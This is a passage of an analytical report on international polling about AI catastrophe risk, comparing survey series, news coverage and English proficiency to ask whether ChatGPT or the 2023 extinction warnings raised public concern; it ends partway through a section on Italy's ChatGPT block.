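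Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) surveyed 125,911 people in 121 countries. It found that 39% expected AI to be mostly helpful and 28% expected it to be mostly harmful, while 30% had no opinion or didn't know. In Eastern Asia, 13% expected it to be mostly harmful, close to the figure from two years earlier.

The World Risk Poll also shows how online panels can mislead. Ipsos, which uses such panels, finds people in emerging economies more positive about AI than people in rich ones. But in the World Risk Poll, people in Southern Asia and most of Africa were more likely to expect harm from AI than help. Only 31% of people in Southern Asia had used the internet in the previous month, so most of them could not have joined an online panel. In Ipsos's 2021 survey, 71% of Indian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, but those respondents came from the minority with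 internet access.

In 2019, only 9% of people in China expected AI to do mostly harm over the next 20 years. That period is long enough to include a catastrophe, but "mostly harm" also covers unfair hiring software or mass unemployment. In each Ipsos wave from 2021 to 2024, at least a quarter of Chinese respondents thought it likely that a rogue AI would cause havoc within a year.

The World Risk Poll can't show whether concern rose after the 2023 statements. Our World in Data (2023) republishes the poll's help-or-harm answers, and its record, last updated in May 2026, covers only 2019 to 2021. A new round of the poll would be valuable, especially for countries where few people are online.

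### Which series bear on catastrophe

| Series | What people judged | Before the 2023 statements | Afterwards | Use as evidence about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos rogue-AI question | Chance that an AI nobody can shut down causes havoc within a year | 2021, 2022 | 2023, 2024 | Direct, but only for the near future |
| Munich AI risk score | AI and robots as a risk to the country | Three waves, 2021–2022 | 2023, 2024, 2025 | Partial, since severe harm is one of several things it measures |
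| Ipsos nervousness question | Feelings about AI products | 2021 | Yearly from mid-2023 | None on its own |
| KPMG trust studies | Trust, emotions and everyday risks | 2022 | 2025 | None on its own |
| World Risk Poll | Help or harm over 20 years | 2019, 2021 | None | None for change |
| Ipsos poll for the Halifax forum | AI weapons, world peace, a defense system out of control | None | Autumn 2023 | Levels only |

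The nervousness figures can still help test whether general unease about AI spilled over into the rogue-AI answers. If that were the only reason those answers rose, belief in a rogue AI should have risen most where nervousness did. Italy, Australia and Chile, where nervousness rose by 18 to 24 points, should then have had some of the largest increases. But their rogue-AI figures rose by only 4 or 5 points between 2021 and 2023, slightly less than the 25-country average. Unease may have added a few points everywhere, which a comparison between countries would miss, but it doesn't explain why belief rose so much more in some countries than in others.

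## ChatGPT or the warnings: the evidence from timing

ChatGPT is the likelier cause if worry about AI began to rise in January 2023, and the extinction statement is likelier if the rise began in June. The surveys were run only once a year, in autumn, so they can't show which happened.

The Ipsos nervousness survey looks more promising, because the extinction statement appeared on the fifth day of its fieldwork. Comparing people who answered on 26–29 May with those who answered from 31 May onward would be a small natural experiment. But Ipsos' published figures combine the two groups, and people who answer an online survey on the first day may differ from those who answer after a reminder. The survey also began after the open letter and the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the comparison could measure only the first ten days of reaction to the extinction statement.

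The UK's AI Safety Summit, held during the autumn 2023 interviews, probably added little to that year's jump in the Munich AI risk score, since scores were about as high a year later.

A few pollsters asked about AI and extinction closer to the events.

| Question | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT, before the open letter | After the letter, before the extinction statement | After the extinction statement |
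|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britons who pick AI from a list of likely causes of extinction | 5% (2016), 7% (early 2022) | | | 17% (31 May–1 June 2023) |
| Americans who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction | | 7% (December 2022) | 12% (April 2023) | 15% (April 2024) |
| Americans concerned that AI will end the human race | | | 46% (3 April 2023) | 43% (20 November 2023) |
| Dutch people who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction | | 11% (December 2022) | | 19% (probably 2024) |

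### Britain, the day after the extinction statement

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three causes from a list of what is most likely to cause human extinction. The share who picked "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% over the next 15 months (YouGov 2023). A survey of 1,747 adults on 21–23 January 2022 also found 7% (YouGov 2022), so the low starting point doesn't depend on one sample. The standard error of the 10-point rise is about 1 point. AI was the only cause whose share rose over this period, so the rise wasn't just a result of people picking more causes.

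Field dates the interviews to 31 May and 1 June 2023 in *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, an entry in a catalogue of British surveys. They began the day after the extinction statement, when it was still in the headlines. The previous wave was nine months before ChatGPT's release. The 10-point rise could therefore have built up gradually from December or happened overnight after the statement, and YouGov's account mentions both ChatGPT and the statement.

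An overnight jump is possible because answers to this question can change quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the share picking nuclear war rose from 43% to 61% within weeks, while YouGov found the shares for other causes effectively unchanged. The AI statement was much smaller news than a major war, but some of the 17% may have picked AI because they remembered a recent headline about AI and extinction, and would have picked something else a month later.

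More Britons came to see AI as a possible cause of extinction, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around 10%. YouGov found that support for government planning against AI threats rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023, so nearly half of the increase came before ChatGPT was released.

*Public attitudes to data and AI*, the UK government's tracker, also found wide recognition of existential risks from AI. It says this likely reflects how visible discussion of those risks had become in the months before the interviews. That is a reasonable guess, but discussion of ChatGPT had also become more visible over the same months.

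YouGov later asked the extinction question in several Western countries. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, the share picking AI ranged from 9% to 16% across the countries, so none was above the British figure from 2023. The American figure in August 2025 was 16%, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The later figures date from two years after the warnings, so they can't show whether or when concern rose in Western Europe.

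### Americans before and after the extinction statement

American surveys come closer to separating the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents have to think of it themselves. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't.

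In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, 6.9% of American respondents named AI. In April 2023, 12.3% did. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 1.78 times 6.9, so the growth is 78%. The percentages match 24 and 43 people in two samples of 350. With samples of that size, the standard error of the change is 2.2 points, so the 5.4-point rise is just under 2.5 standard errors.

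The extinction statement can't have caused this rise, because it came out at the end of May. The open letter could have, since it was only weeks old in April, when the Observatory was showing participants CNN and CNBC interviews about a pause. The Observatory suggests that press coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise. At least 80% of respondents in each of its April surveys knew of the chatbot, but they could easily have known of the letter too.

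A year later the figure was 15%. With samples of about 300, a rise of under 3 points could be noise, so it isn't clear evidence that the extinction statement made more Americans think of AI as a cause of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports much larger rises afterwards, to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory tentatively attributes the last rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI. It calls its measure rough and says that some participants don't take the questions seriously.

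A much larger poll also shows no lasting rise after the extinction statement. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults on 3 April, days after the open letter made the news, and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults on 20 November, after the extinction statement and the UK summit, the figure was 43%. The 3-point fall is slightly larger than sampling noise would usually produce, though rounding and weighting make that uncertain.

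The April figure might have been too high, because an earlier question in the same poll quoted the open letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov checked this by polling 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It moved the question about the pause to the end, added eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%.

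The follow-up also showed how readily people express concern when asked about a specific danger. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion ending it.

Americans' answers to the rogue-AI question rose by 10 points between the autumns of 2022 and 2023. If the two measures moved together, most of that rise had happened by early April. But they may not have, since one is about havoc within a year and the other is about the end of humanity. The extinction statement could also have raised concern in June and lost its effect by November, and YouGov's two polls would not show this.

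Polls about the statement itself don't fill the gap. In a survey on 2–3 June by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, 59% of American adults agreed with it, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In the July poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 70% agreed. The 11-point difference may not reflect a rise in agreement, because the pollsters and the populations differ. Agreeing that a risk deserves priority is also different from expecting the disaster.

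### The Dutch figures

The Netherlands is the one non-English-speaking country where the Existential Risk Observatory asked its open question before the warnings. About 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, according to Rethink Priorities, compared with 7% of Americans. That first study had 500 participants, in ten surveys of 50. If 350 were American and 150 Dutch, judging from the percentages, only 16 or 17 Dutch respondents named AI. The margin of error for the Dutch figure is about 5 points, so the Dutch may have been no more aware of the idea than the Americans.

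PauseAI gives a later figure of 19% for the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and an American figure of 15% that matches the April 2024 wave. A Dutch rise from 11% to 19% would be statistically significant at the usual threshold if the second sample had about 300 people. It would also be as large as the American rise over roughly the same period, which is what we would expect from a worldwide shock.

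But the 19% looks doubtful, because a better British survey found only 9% naming AI. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults almost the same open question and weighted the answers by age, education, vote and other characteristics. Sampling noise would rarely produce such a wide gap between the two surveys, so the organizations probably reached different kinds of people or coded answers differently. The Dutch 19% could be too high for the same reason.

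The Observatory also recruits through Prolific, an English-language website that pays people to take part in studies. Dutch people who use it can read English, and many could have followed the warnings in that language. Even a clear rise in concern among them would be weak evidence of a rise among Dutch people who get their news only in Dutch.

The British survey helps interpret YouGov's series. YouGov's 17% in 2023 came from people who were shown AI on a list, while the 9% came a year later from people who weren't prompted. Some people apparently find extinction by AI plausible when a pollster suggests it but don't think of it themselves. Rethink Priorities adds that others may think of it but worry about looking silly.

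### Germany and France in the first half of 2023

National polls in Germany and France were taken at useful times, but their questions aren't comparable. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry's association, published a survey of 1,007 people on 23 February, a month before the open letter. Of those surveyed, 73% saw AI as an opportunity and 24% saw it as a danger. In April, after the letter, the Centre for AI Risks & Impacts (KIRA) surveyed 2,500 German adults. PauseAI reports that 40% expected AI's influence on the world to be negative, 40% mixed and 14% positive.

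The jump from 24% to 40% in two months may not be the effect of a warning, because one question was about whether AI is a danger and the other was about whether it will have a bad influence. Neither figure measures belief in a catastrophe. An industry association and a center for AI risks may also frame their questions differently. *Little trust in the state when it comes to AI regulation*, a summary of the KIRA survey by the German research institute bidt, reports that general attitudes toward AI initially formed no clear picture.

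French firms polled more often. Ipsos' *Les Français, l'intelligence artificielle et Chat GPT* (2023) is based on 1,000 interviews on 8 and 9 March, after ChatGPT's release and two weeks before the open letter. Cluster17 (2023) interviewed 2,242 people on 15 and 16 April, between the letter and the extinction statement. It described the French as mistrustful of AI and found that knowledge of AI and ChatGPT was very uneven, which matters for any explanation that depends on people having tried the chatbot. Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023) followed in May. Each firm wrote its own questionnaire, so a difference between the March and May results doesn't show that opinion changed.

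A second Cluster17 survey, of 1,563 people, might have provided a comparison from after the extinction statement, but its date is unclear. The cover of *Rapport des Français à robotisation et à l'IA* (2023) gives the dates as 10–11 June, eleven days after the statement, but the methodology page gives them as 10–11 May, nearly three weeks before it.

The French survey with an earlier baseline, Viavoice (2023), measures trust in AI. In June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement, it found that 51% of French people trusted AI and 43% did not. Trust was lower than in Viavoice's surveys from 2018 to 2020, but the decline could have begun at any time after 2020. Among people skeptical of AI, 67% cited the fear of humans losing control of it, the same share as cited malicious use.

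The yearly trackers have figures for Spain, Italy, Japan, South Korea, China and Brazil from before and after the events of 2023, but they can't show in which month opinion changed.

### How much a warning changes people's minds

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning because researchers decide who sees it. The largest, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. It also shows how much such talk changes people's views of catastrophe.

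The researchers ran three experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential risk. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

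Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The existential headlines raised ratings of existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but the increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Even after reading about extinction, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

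Studies without a control group report larger effects. In the Observatory's first study, people watched a video or read an article about AI and extinction, such as a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023, American participants' estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on what they watched or read. An essay in *Time* calling for a shutdown of AI development had the largest effect.

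At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares recorded a rise from 50.5% to 56.9% among 89 people who answered before and after. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal moved by 3. In all these studies, people gave an estimate, heard an argument for a higher one, and then answered again. Some may have raised their estimates because they could guess the study's purpose.

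People can also become more convinced of a risk without wanting to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilizing theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children were the most mobilizing. Journalists and campaigners who noticed this would have had a reason to talk about themes other than existential risk.

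### Could the warnings alone have raised concern by 7 points?

Belief in a rogue AI rose by about 7 points both in the average country and in the average non-English-speaking one. Hoes and Gilardi's result gives a rough idea of whether the warnings could have done that by themselves:

national rise = share of people reached × rise among those people × share of the effect that lasts

Their 0.28 points must first become a change in the share of people who say "likely". The article gives no standard deviation for the ratings, so suppose it is 1.2, a plausible figure for a five-point scale. The headlines then moved people by 0.28/1.2, or 0.23 standard deviations. Suppose too that views follow a bell curve and that 27.5% of people start above the line for "likely", as in the autumn 2022 average. Moving the whole curve up by 0.23 puts this share above the line:

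1 − Φ(0.598 − 0.233) = 35.8%

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The calculated rise among people who saw the warnings is 8.3 points. It would be 10 points if the standard deviation were 1.0, and 7 points if it were 1.4. The weaker result on the ten-point scale gives a rise of only 4.3 points, if the standard deviation on that scale is 2.5.

The Ipsos interviews took place five months after the extinction statement and seven after the open letter, so some of the effect would have faded. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but didn't test this itself.

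| Share of adults the warnings reached | Rise if the whole effect lasts | Rise if half lasts | Rise if half lasts, using the ten-point result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 8.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

To raise concern by 7 points, the warnings would have had to reach about 85% of adults and lose none of their effect. If half the effect had faded, even reaching every adult would not have been enough. Reaching people was also probably harder than the table implies, because participants read five items in a row, while a television viewer in Warsaw may have seen one short report.

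The calculation may be too low, mainly because the participants were Americans and Britons in 2024, many of whom had already heard the warnings. If people hearing them for the first time reacted twice as strongly, the rise among them would be about 17 points. To produce a 7-point rise among all adults, the warnings would then have had to reach 40% of them if the effect didn't fade, or 80% if half of it faded. Months of news coverage could also have had a larger effect than reading five headlines in one sitting.

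The warnings seem more likely to have raised concern by 2 points than by 7. A 2-point effect would be too small to detect in a single country, where changes of less than 4 or 5 points can't be distinguished from noise. It is also about the size of the extra rise in the Anglophone countries on the rogue-AI question. The warnings may therefore have added a little to a rise that mostly had another cause, but their effect would be barely visible in the surveys.

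A similar calculation for ChatGPT is even less certain. In YouGov's April 2023 follow-up, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If using the tools caused the whole 26-point gap, concern would rise by 7 points once 27% of adults switched from never using them to using them often. But adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and over (60% to 30%), and if they also used AI more, part of the gap is due to age. Frequent users were not more fearful in general, since they and non-users were almost equally likely to worry about nuclear weapons ending the human race.

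## English-language news and knowledge of English

People in Brazil could have heard about the open letter or the extinction statement directly, by following the news in English, or through translation, from a Brazilian journalist's report in Portuguese. Translation here includes reports that only summarized the story. Direct exposure depends on how many people know English, and translation depends on what local editors decide to publish.

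Belief in a rogue AI did not rise more in countries where people know English well, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, than in Brazil, Mexico or China. It should have if direct exposure to English-language news had mattered most. The influence of translated coverage is harder to rule out, because newspapers in Spain and Germany picked up the warnings quickly.

### The warnings in Spanish and German newspapers

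Within a week of the open letter making the news, *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023), in the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, reported that almost 3,000 leaders had signed it, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The article also quoted Stuart Russell's fear that building superhuman intelligence could be the ruin of the human race. Readers saw the warning alongside a rebuttal, because the headline said that slowing development was not the solution.

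A month later, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. The New York Times published the story in English on 1 May 2023 and in Spanish two days later. González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Intereses editoriales en el debate sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, compared the articles that ten national Spanish newspapers based on it. Editors moved some facts to the top, left others out, added material and opinions, and sometimes distorted the original, so the version of Hinton's warning that Spanish readers got depended on the newspaper. The study included only newspapers that had used the story, so it can't show how many ignored it.

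For *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) collected 912 articles mentioning AI from 12 Spanish newspapers between 23 April and 23 May 2023, after the open letter and before the extinction statement. They used software to tag passages by subject, kept those tagged as ethical, and sorted 344 of them by hand into 14 themes. The risk that AI will destroy humanity and the need for ethical standards tied as the most common themes, at 11.5% each. Malicious use followed at 10.1%, and potential benefits accounted for 5.6%. Large technology companies were the leading voices in the debate, while politicians and civil society had little part in it.

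The 11.5% amounts to only about 40 passages across 912 Spanish press articles. The true number is probably higher, since the software could have missed passages about extinction that it didn't tag as ethical. Even so, someone who read a few articles about AI that month could easily have seen no mention of extinction.

*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, found 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and the start of April 2024. Coverage peaked in spring 2023, around the time of the open letter. Earlier articles had mostly quoted people who used the technology or felt its effects. In April 2023, 35% of the people quoted were building AI systems, 18% were assessing the ethics of AI, and 15% were users or people affected by it. The researchers suggest that the letter briefly changed the public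 picture of chatbots from handy tools to a potentially dangerous technology.

English-speaking celebrities did not dominate the German debate. Among 1,247 quoted speakers, Musk appeared 33 times and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 32 times, less than 3% each. Businesspeople and scientists each made up about 30%. The researchers recorded where speakers were based but published no breakdown by country, so the total share from English-speaking countries is unknown.

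There was also little German coverage. The 905 articles were 0.11% of everything the ten publications printed, or about five articles per publication per month. That is little repetition for agenda-setting, although the count leaves out articles about AI in general. CAIS's *MeMo:KI*, which has tracked 34 German news outlets monthly since 2021, finds that coverage of AI is mainly about the economy and mentions opportunities more than risks, so Germans who followed the news in 2023 probably read more about productivity than about extinction.

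### Tone, and the languages nobody has studied much

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) examined 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The number of headlines rose every month, from 44 in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023. Growth was well under way before the open letter, as one would expect if ChatGPT started it.

The researchers also scored each headline for "AI anxiety", based on features such as AI performing the action, references to an uncertain future, and mentions of AI replacing people or escaping control. Three English-language newspapers, the Manchester Evening News, The Guardian and The New York Times, had the highest scores. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Le Monde and La Voz de Galicia had the lowest. This fits the larger rise in AI risk scores in English-speaking countries. But the measure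 also counts question marks and other clickbait devices, so some of the difference may reflect house style. The scores started to fall in March 2023, the month of the open letter, which suggests that the letter did not set off a wave of frightening headlines.

Fear of disaster also appeared in Dutch and Brazilian newspapers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. The extinction statement also mentions nuclear war, but the study covers articles from as early as three years before it, so the newspapers need not have taken the comparison from the statement.

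Other coverage was less alarming. Ranieri, in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 104 articles from the Brazilian newspapers O Globo and Folha de S.Paulo and found them superficial and uncritical, with little diversity of opinion. In Argentina, La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial según la incomprensión humana* mocked the warnings as the kind of natural stupidity that predicts human extinction whenever a technology becomes commonplace. Readers of that column heard about the danger but got no new reason to fear it.

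Researchers know much less about East Asia. In *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 studies published since 2020, 23 of which covered only English-speaking media. Among the studies of a single non-English-speaking country, he lists two on China, one on South Korea and none on Japan. One of the studies on China came out in 2022, before the warnings. Researchers can therefore mostly only guess how often Japanese or Korean newspapers reported the 2023 statements, and in what tone.

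Some international studies don't fill this gap because they use only English-language news. Sanguinetti summarizes a study by Ittefaq and colleagues of English-language newspapers in 12 countries, which found more negative coverage of AI in the global North and more positive coverage in the South. In countries where most people read another language, such newspapers write largely for foreigners, officials and an educated minority. They can't show what everyone else read, or whether a warning kept its meaning in translation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries, also relies on English-language news and acknowledges that it may miss local views in places such as India and South Africa. It also leaves out Latin America.

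Translation can change a story's focus, even when the translation appears quickly. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) attributes differences between English- and Spanish-language coverage partly to local labor markets and regulation, and partly to the dominant technology companies being based in the global North.

### Did concern rise more where people know English?

The language-school company EF publishes a yearly index of English skills. The 2023 edition is based on the results of 2.2 million adults in 113 countries and regions who took EF's tests in 2022, so the warnings can't have affected the scores (EF, 2023). The table compares four countries near the top of the index with six that had low scores. The last two columns show Ipsos data on the percentage-point change in the share of people who expected a rogue AI.

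| Country | EF score | World rank | Rogue-AI change 2022–23 | Same, minus asteroid change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 647 | 1 | +10 | +13 |
| Sweden | 609 | 6 | +3 | +4 |
| Belgium | 608 | 7 | +11 | +8 |
| Germany | 604 | 10 | −1 | +5 |
| *Average* | 617 | | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Turkey | 493 | 66 | +9 | +5 |
| Brazil | 487 | 70 | +11 | +10 |
| China | 464 | 82 | +12 | +6 |
| Japan | 457 | 87 | +5 | +5 |
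| Mexico | 451 | 89 | +10 | +7 |
| Thailand | 416 | 101 | −2 | 0 |
| *Average* | 461 | | +7.5 | +5.5 |

Concern rose more in the countries with weak English, but less if the asteroid answers are subtracted. When 2021 is averaged with 2022, and 2023 with 2024, concern rose by the same 7.6 points in the first four countries and in the other five that have figures for all four years.

Ten hand-picked countries could mislead, so it is better to use all 24 countries where English has no official role. A rank correlation compares a country's place in one list with its place in another:

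ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, d is the difference between a country's places in the two lists, and n is the number of countries. A value of 1 means the lists have the same order, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. China comes 21st of the 24 for English and first for the rise in concern, so its d is 20. Germany comes fourth and 23rd, so its d is −19. The squared differences add up to 2,104, which gives 1 − 12,624/13,800, or 0.09. Allowing for tied places lowers this to 0.08.

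| Change compared with English skills | Countries | Rank correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue-AI answers, 2022–23 | 24 | +0.08 | 0.41 |
| Same, minus asteroid change | 24 | +0.06 | 0.41 |
| Rogue-AI answers, 2021–22 average to 2023–24 average | 22 | +0.01 | 0.43 |
| Rogue-AI answers, 2022–23, with India, Singapore and South Africa | 27 | +0.11 | 0.38 |
| Rogue-AI answers, 2022–23, Europe without Turkey | 11 | −0.20 | 0.62 |
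| Munich AI risk score, 2022–23 | 6 | +0.60 | 0.89 |

The rogue-AI correlations are close to zero however one measures the change. But with only 24 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5, so a modest link between English and concern remains possible.

The Munich index seems to show a stronger link, but this depends on China and Japan, which have the weakest English of the six countries and whose scores rose least or fell most. Without them, the correlation among Germany, Italy, France and Brazil is −0.2, though four countries are too few to establish whether there is a link. China's score also moved in the same direction as its scores for most other risks.

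Concern rose about as much in countries where few people know English well as in countries where many do. Belief in a rogue AI rose by an average of 6.3 points in the eight countries with the lowest EF English proficiency scores, 6.5 in the eight with the highest, and 8.0 in the eight between them. Whatever caused most of the rise didn't require people to know English.

### Problems with the English scores

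EF tests volunteers who have internet access and enough interest in their English to take a test. Their median age is 26. The score measures how well these people know English, not how many people in the country know it. A country where only a small elite speaks English, but speaks it well, could outrank one where half the population speaks basic English. India ranks 60th, level with Bangladesh and behind France, although it has a large English-language press.

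Countries with better English also tend to be richer and more developed. EF reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 between its scores and eight international indexes, including measures of productivity, human development, innovation and political freedom. If something else raised concern more in poorer countries, it could have hidden a real effect of English. Comparing countries within one region reduces this problem. The correlation between English skills and the rise in concern is slightly negative in Europe, as the table shows, and −0.35 among the six Latin American countries. Concern rose by 7 points in Argentina, which has the best English of the six, and by 10 in Mexico, which has the weakest. Both groups are small, but there is no sign of a hidden positive effect in either.

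In countries such as China and Brazil, Ipsos' samples are more urban and educated, so they may also know more English than the national score implies. EF gave Jakarta a score of 531, the same as France, while Indonesia as a whole scored 473. Rio de Janeiro scored 513 and Beijing 514, both well above their national averages but below France. Mexico City scored only 462, so an urban sample would not close the wide gap in English between Mexico and the Netherlands, yet belief in a rogue AI rose as much in Mexico as in the Netherlands.

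### Direct exposure and translation

A flat correlation is bad news for direct exposure and tells us little about translation. Suppose that a share *d* of a country's adults hears the warnings in English, and that a share *t* of everyone else hears them in the local language. The total share who hear them is then

d + (1 − d) × t

The next table uses invented shares and assumes that the warnings raise concern by 8 points among people who hear them. That is about the effect the headline experiments imply before any of it fades.

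| | Rise where 5% hear the warnings in English | Rise where 40% do | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Translation reaches 60% of everyone else | 5.0 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

If the warnings had reached people only in English, concern should barely have risen in countries where hardly anyone follows English-language news. But it rose by 10 to 12 points in Mexico, Brazil and China, or by 6 to 10 after subtracting the asteroid answers, and direct exposure to English-language news can't explain increases that large. Such exposure could have added a point or two in the Netherlands or Belgium, but that is too small to detect with sampling errors of 4 or 5 points.

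With good translation, concern rises in both countries and the gap between them shrinks to about a point, which would produce a correlation near zero in these data. The flat result is therefore what we would expect if news agencies carried the warnings everywhere within days, and the Spanish and German studies suggest that the news spread about that fast.

ChatGPT would produce the same pattern, so the flat result can't separate translation from a worldwide shock.

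If translated news raised concern, it should have done so more where people speak one of the smaller hub languages that Ronen and colleagues identified. Concern rose by an average of 7.4 points in the 11 countries that mainly speak Spanish, German, French, Portuguese or Chinese, and by 6.5 points in the other 13. The gap is 0.8 points before rounding, with a standard error of 1.8.

Subtracting the asteroid answers widens the gap to 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.3. This result is at the edge of statistical significance and is the strongest support for translation in the Ipsos data, but it is still weak. Six of the eleven countries are Spanish-speaking and share much of their news, so they are not six independent cases. The countries outside the hubs also include Malaysia and Thailand, which started high.

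A translated article published in Madrid or New York can reach readers in all of the six Spanish-speaking countries surveyed, so shared news should have made their changes in belief more alike. But belief in a rogue AI rose by 9 or 10 points in Spain, Mexico and Chile, by 7 in Argentina, and by only 1 in Colombia and Peru. Subtracting the asteroid answers narrows the range to between 4 and 10 points. The resulting average of 7.5 is only about a point above that of the other 18 countries, so shared Spanish-language news doesn't seem to have made much difference.

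Coverage is also a poor guide to how belief changed. The open letter coincided with a peak in German coverage, yet the German rogue-AI figure fell by one point, while Spain's rose by 10. No study has linked the news Germans read to their poll answers.

### Comparing people in the same country

Country averages can't show who changed their minds. The rise in Brazil might have come entirely from people who read English-language news or from those who don't read English. The obvious test is to compare the two groups within Brazil before and after the warnings.

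No study of this kind seems to exist for the 2023 statements. According to Sanguinetti's review, many researchers across the field mention the lack of work linking news coverage to public opinion, but few try to do it. The headline experiments and the Existential Risk Observatory's Dutch surveys can't be used to compare people who read English with people who don't, because all their participants could read English.

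The rise was no larger in countries with more urban and educated Ipsos samples, as it should have been if people who read foreign news had driven it. This is indirect and weak evidence against that explanation, because those countries differ from the rest in many other ways.

Canada would be a natural place to look, since about a fifth of Canadians speak mainly French and live under the same government as their English-speaking neighbors. Canada also had the largest rise of any country. But one national sample would not be enough. With 200 French speakers and 800 English speakers in each wave, and about a quarter of people expecting a rogue AI, the standard error of the difference-in-differences would be

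√(0.1875 × (2/200 + 2/800)) = 4.8 points.

The rise among English speakers would have to exceed the rise among French speakers by more than 9 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

Pooling many countries would work much better. If 6,000 of 18,000 respondents in each wave followed news in English, the standard error would be about 1 point, and pollsters could detect a gap of 2 points, which is roughly the size of effect the warnings could plausibly have had. They would need to ask which languages people read the news in, whether they had heard of the statements, and whether they had used ChatGPT, which at first worked best in English.

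## Domestic AI events and economic expectations

Between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, belief in a rogue AI rose by 10 points in France and fell by 1 point in Germany. English isn't an official language in either country, and people in both could use ChatGPT. Local conditions, such as national events and economic expectations, might explain such differences.

In 2023, a domestic event would have had to add about 8 points to a country's change to make it stand out, because the changes in the 24 non-English-speaking countries had a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

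### AlphaGo in Seoul

In Seoul in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. The match was front-page news in South Korea. Within days, the government promised about 1 trillion won for AI research over five years.

None of the trackers goes back that far, so they can't show whether the match frightened Koreans at the time.

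Later surveys show little sign of lasting alarm. In early 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share among the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), based on a 2024 survey of 29 countries, found South Koreans unusually comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. The Japanese were too, although Japan had no AlphaGo match, so the match probably isn't the reason. The South Korean government's spending suggests national ambition, but neither survey measured national pride.

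### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered the block on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because of how OpenAI handled personal data and its failure to check users' ages. The order came within days of the open letter, so Italians heard about both at about the same time, though the order had nothing to do with catastrophe.

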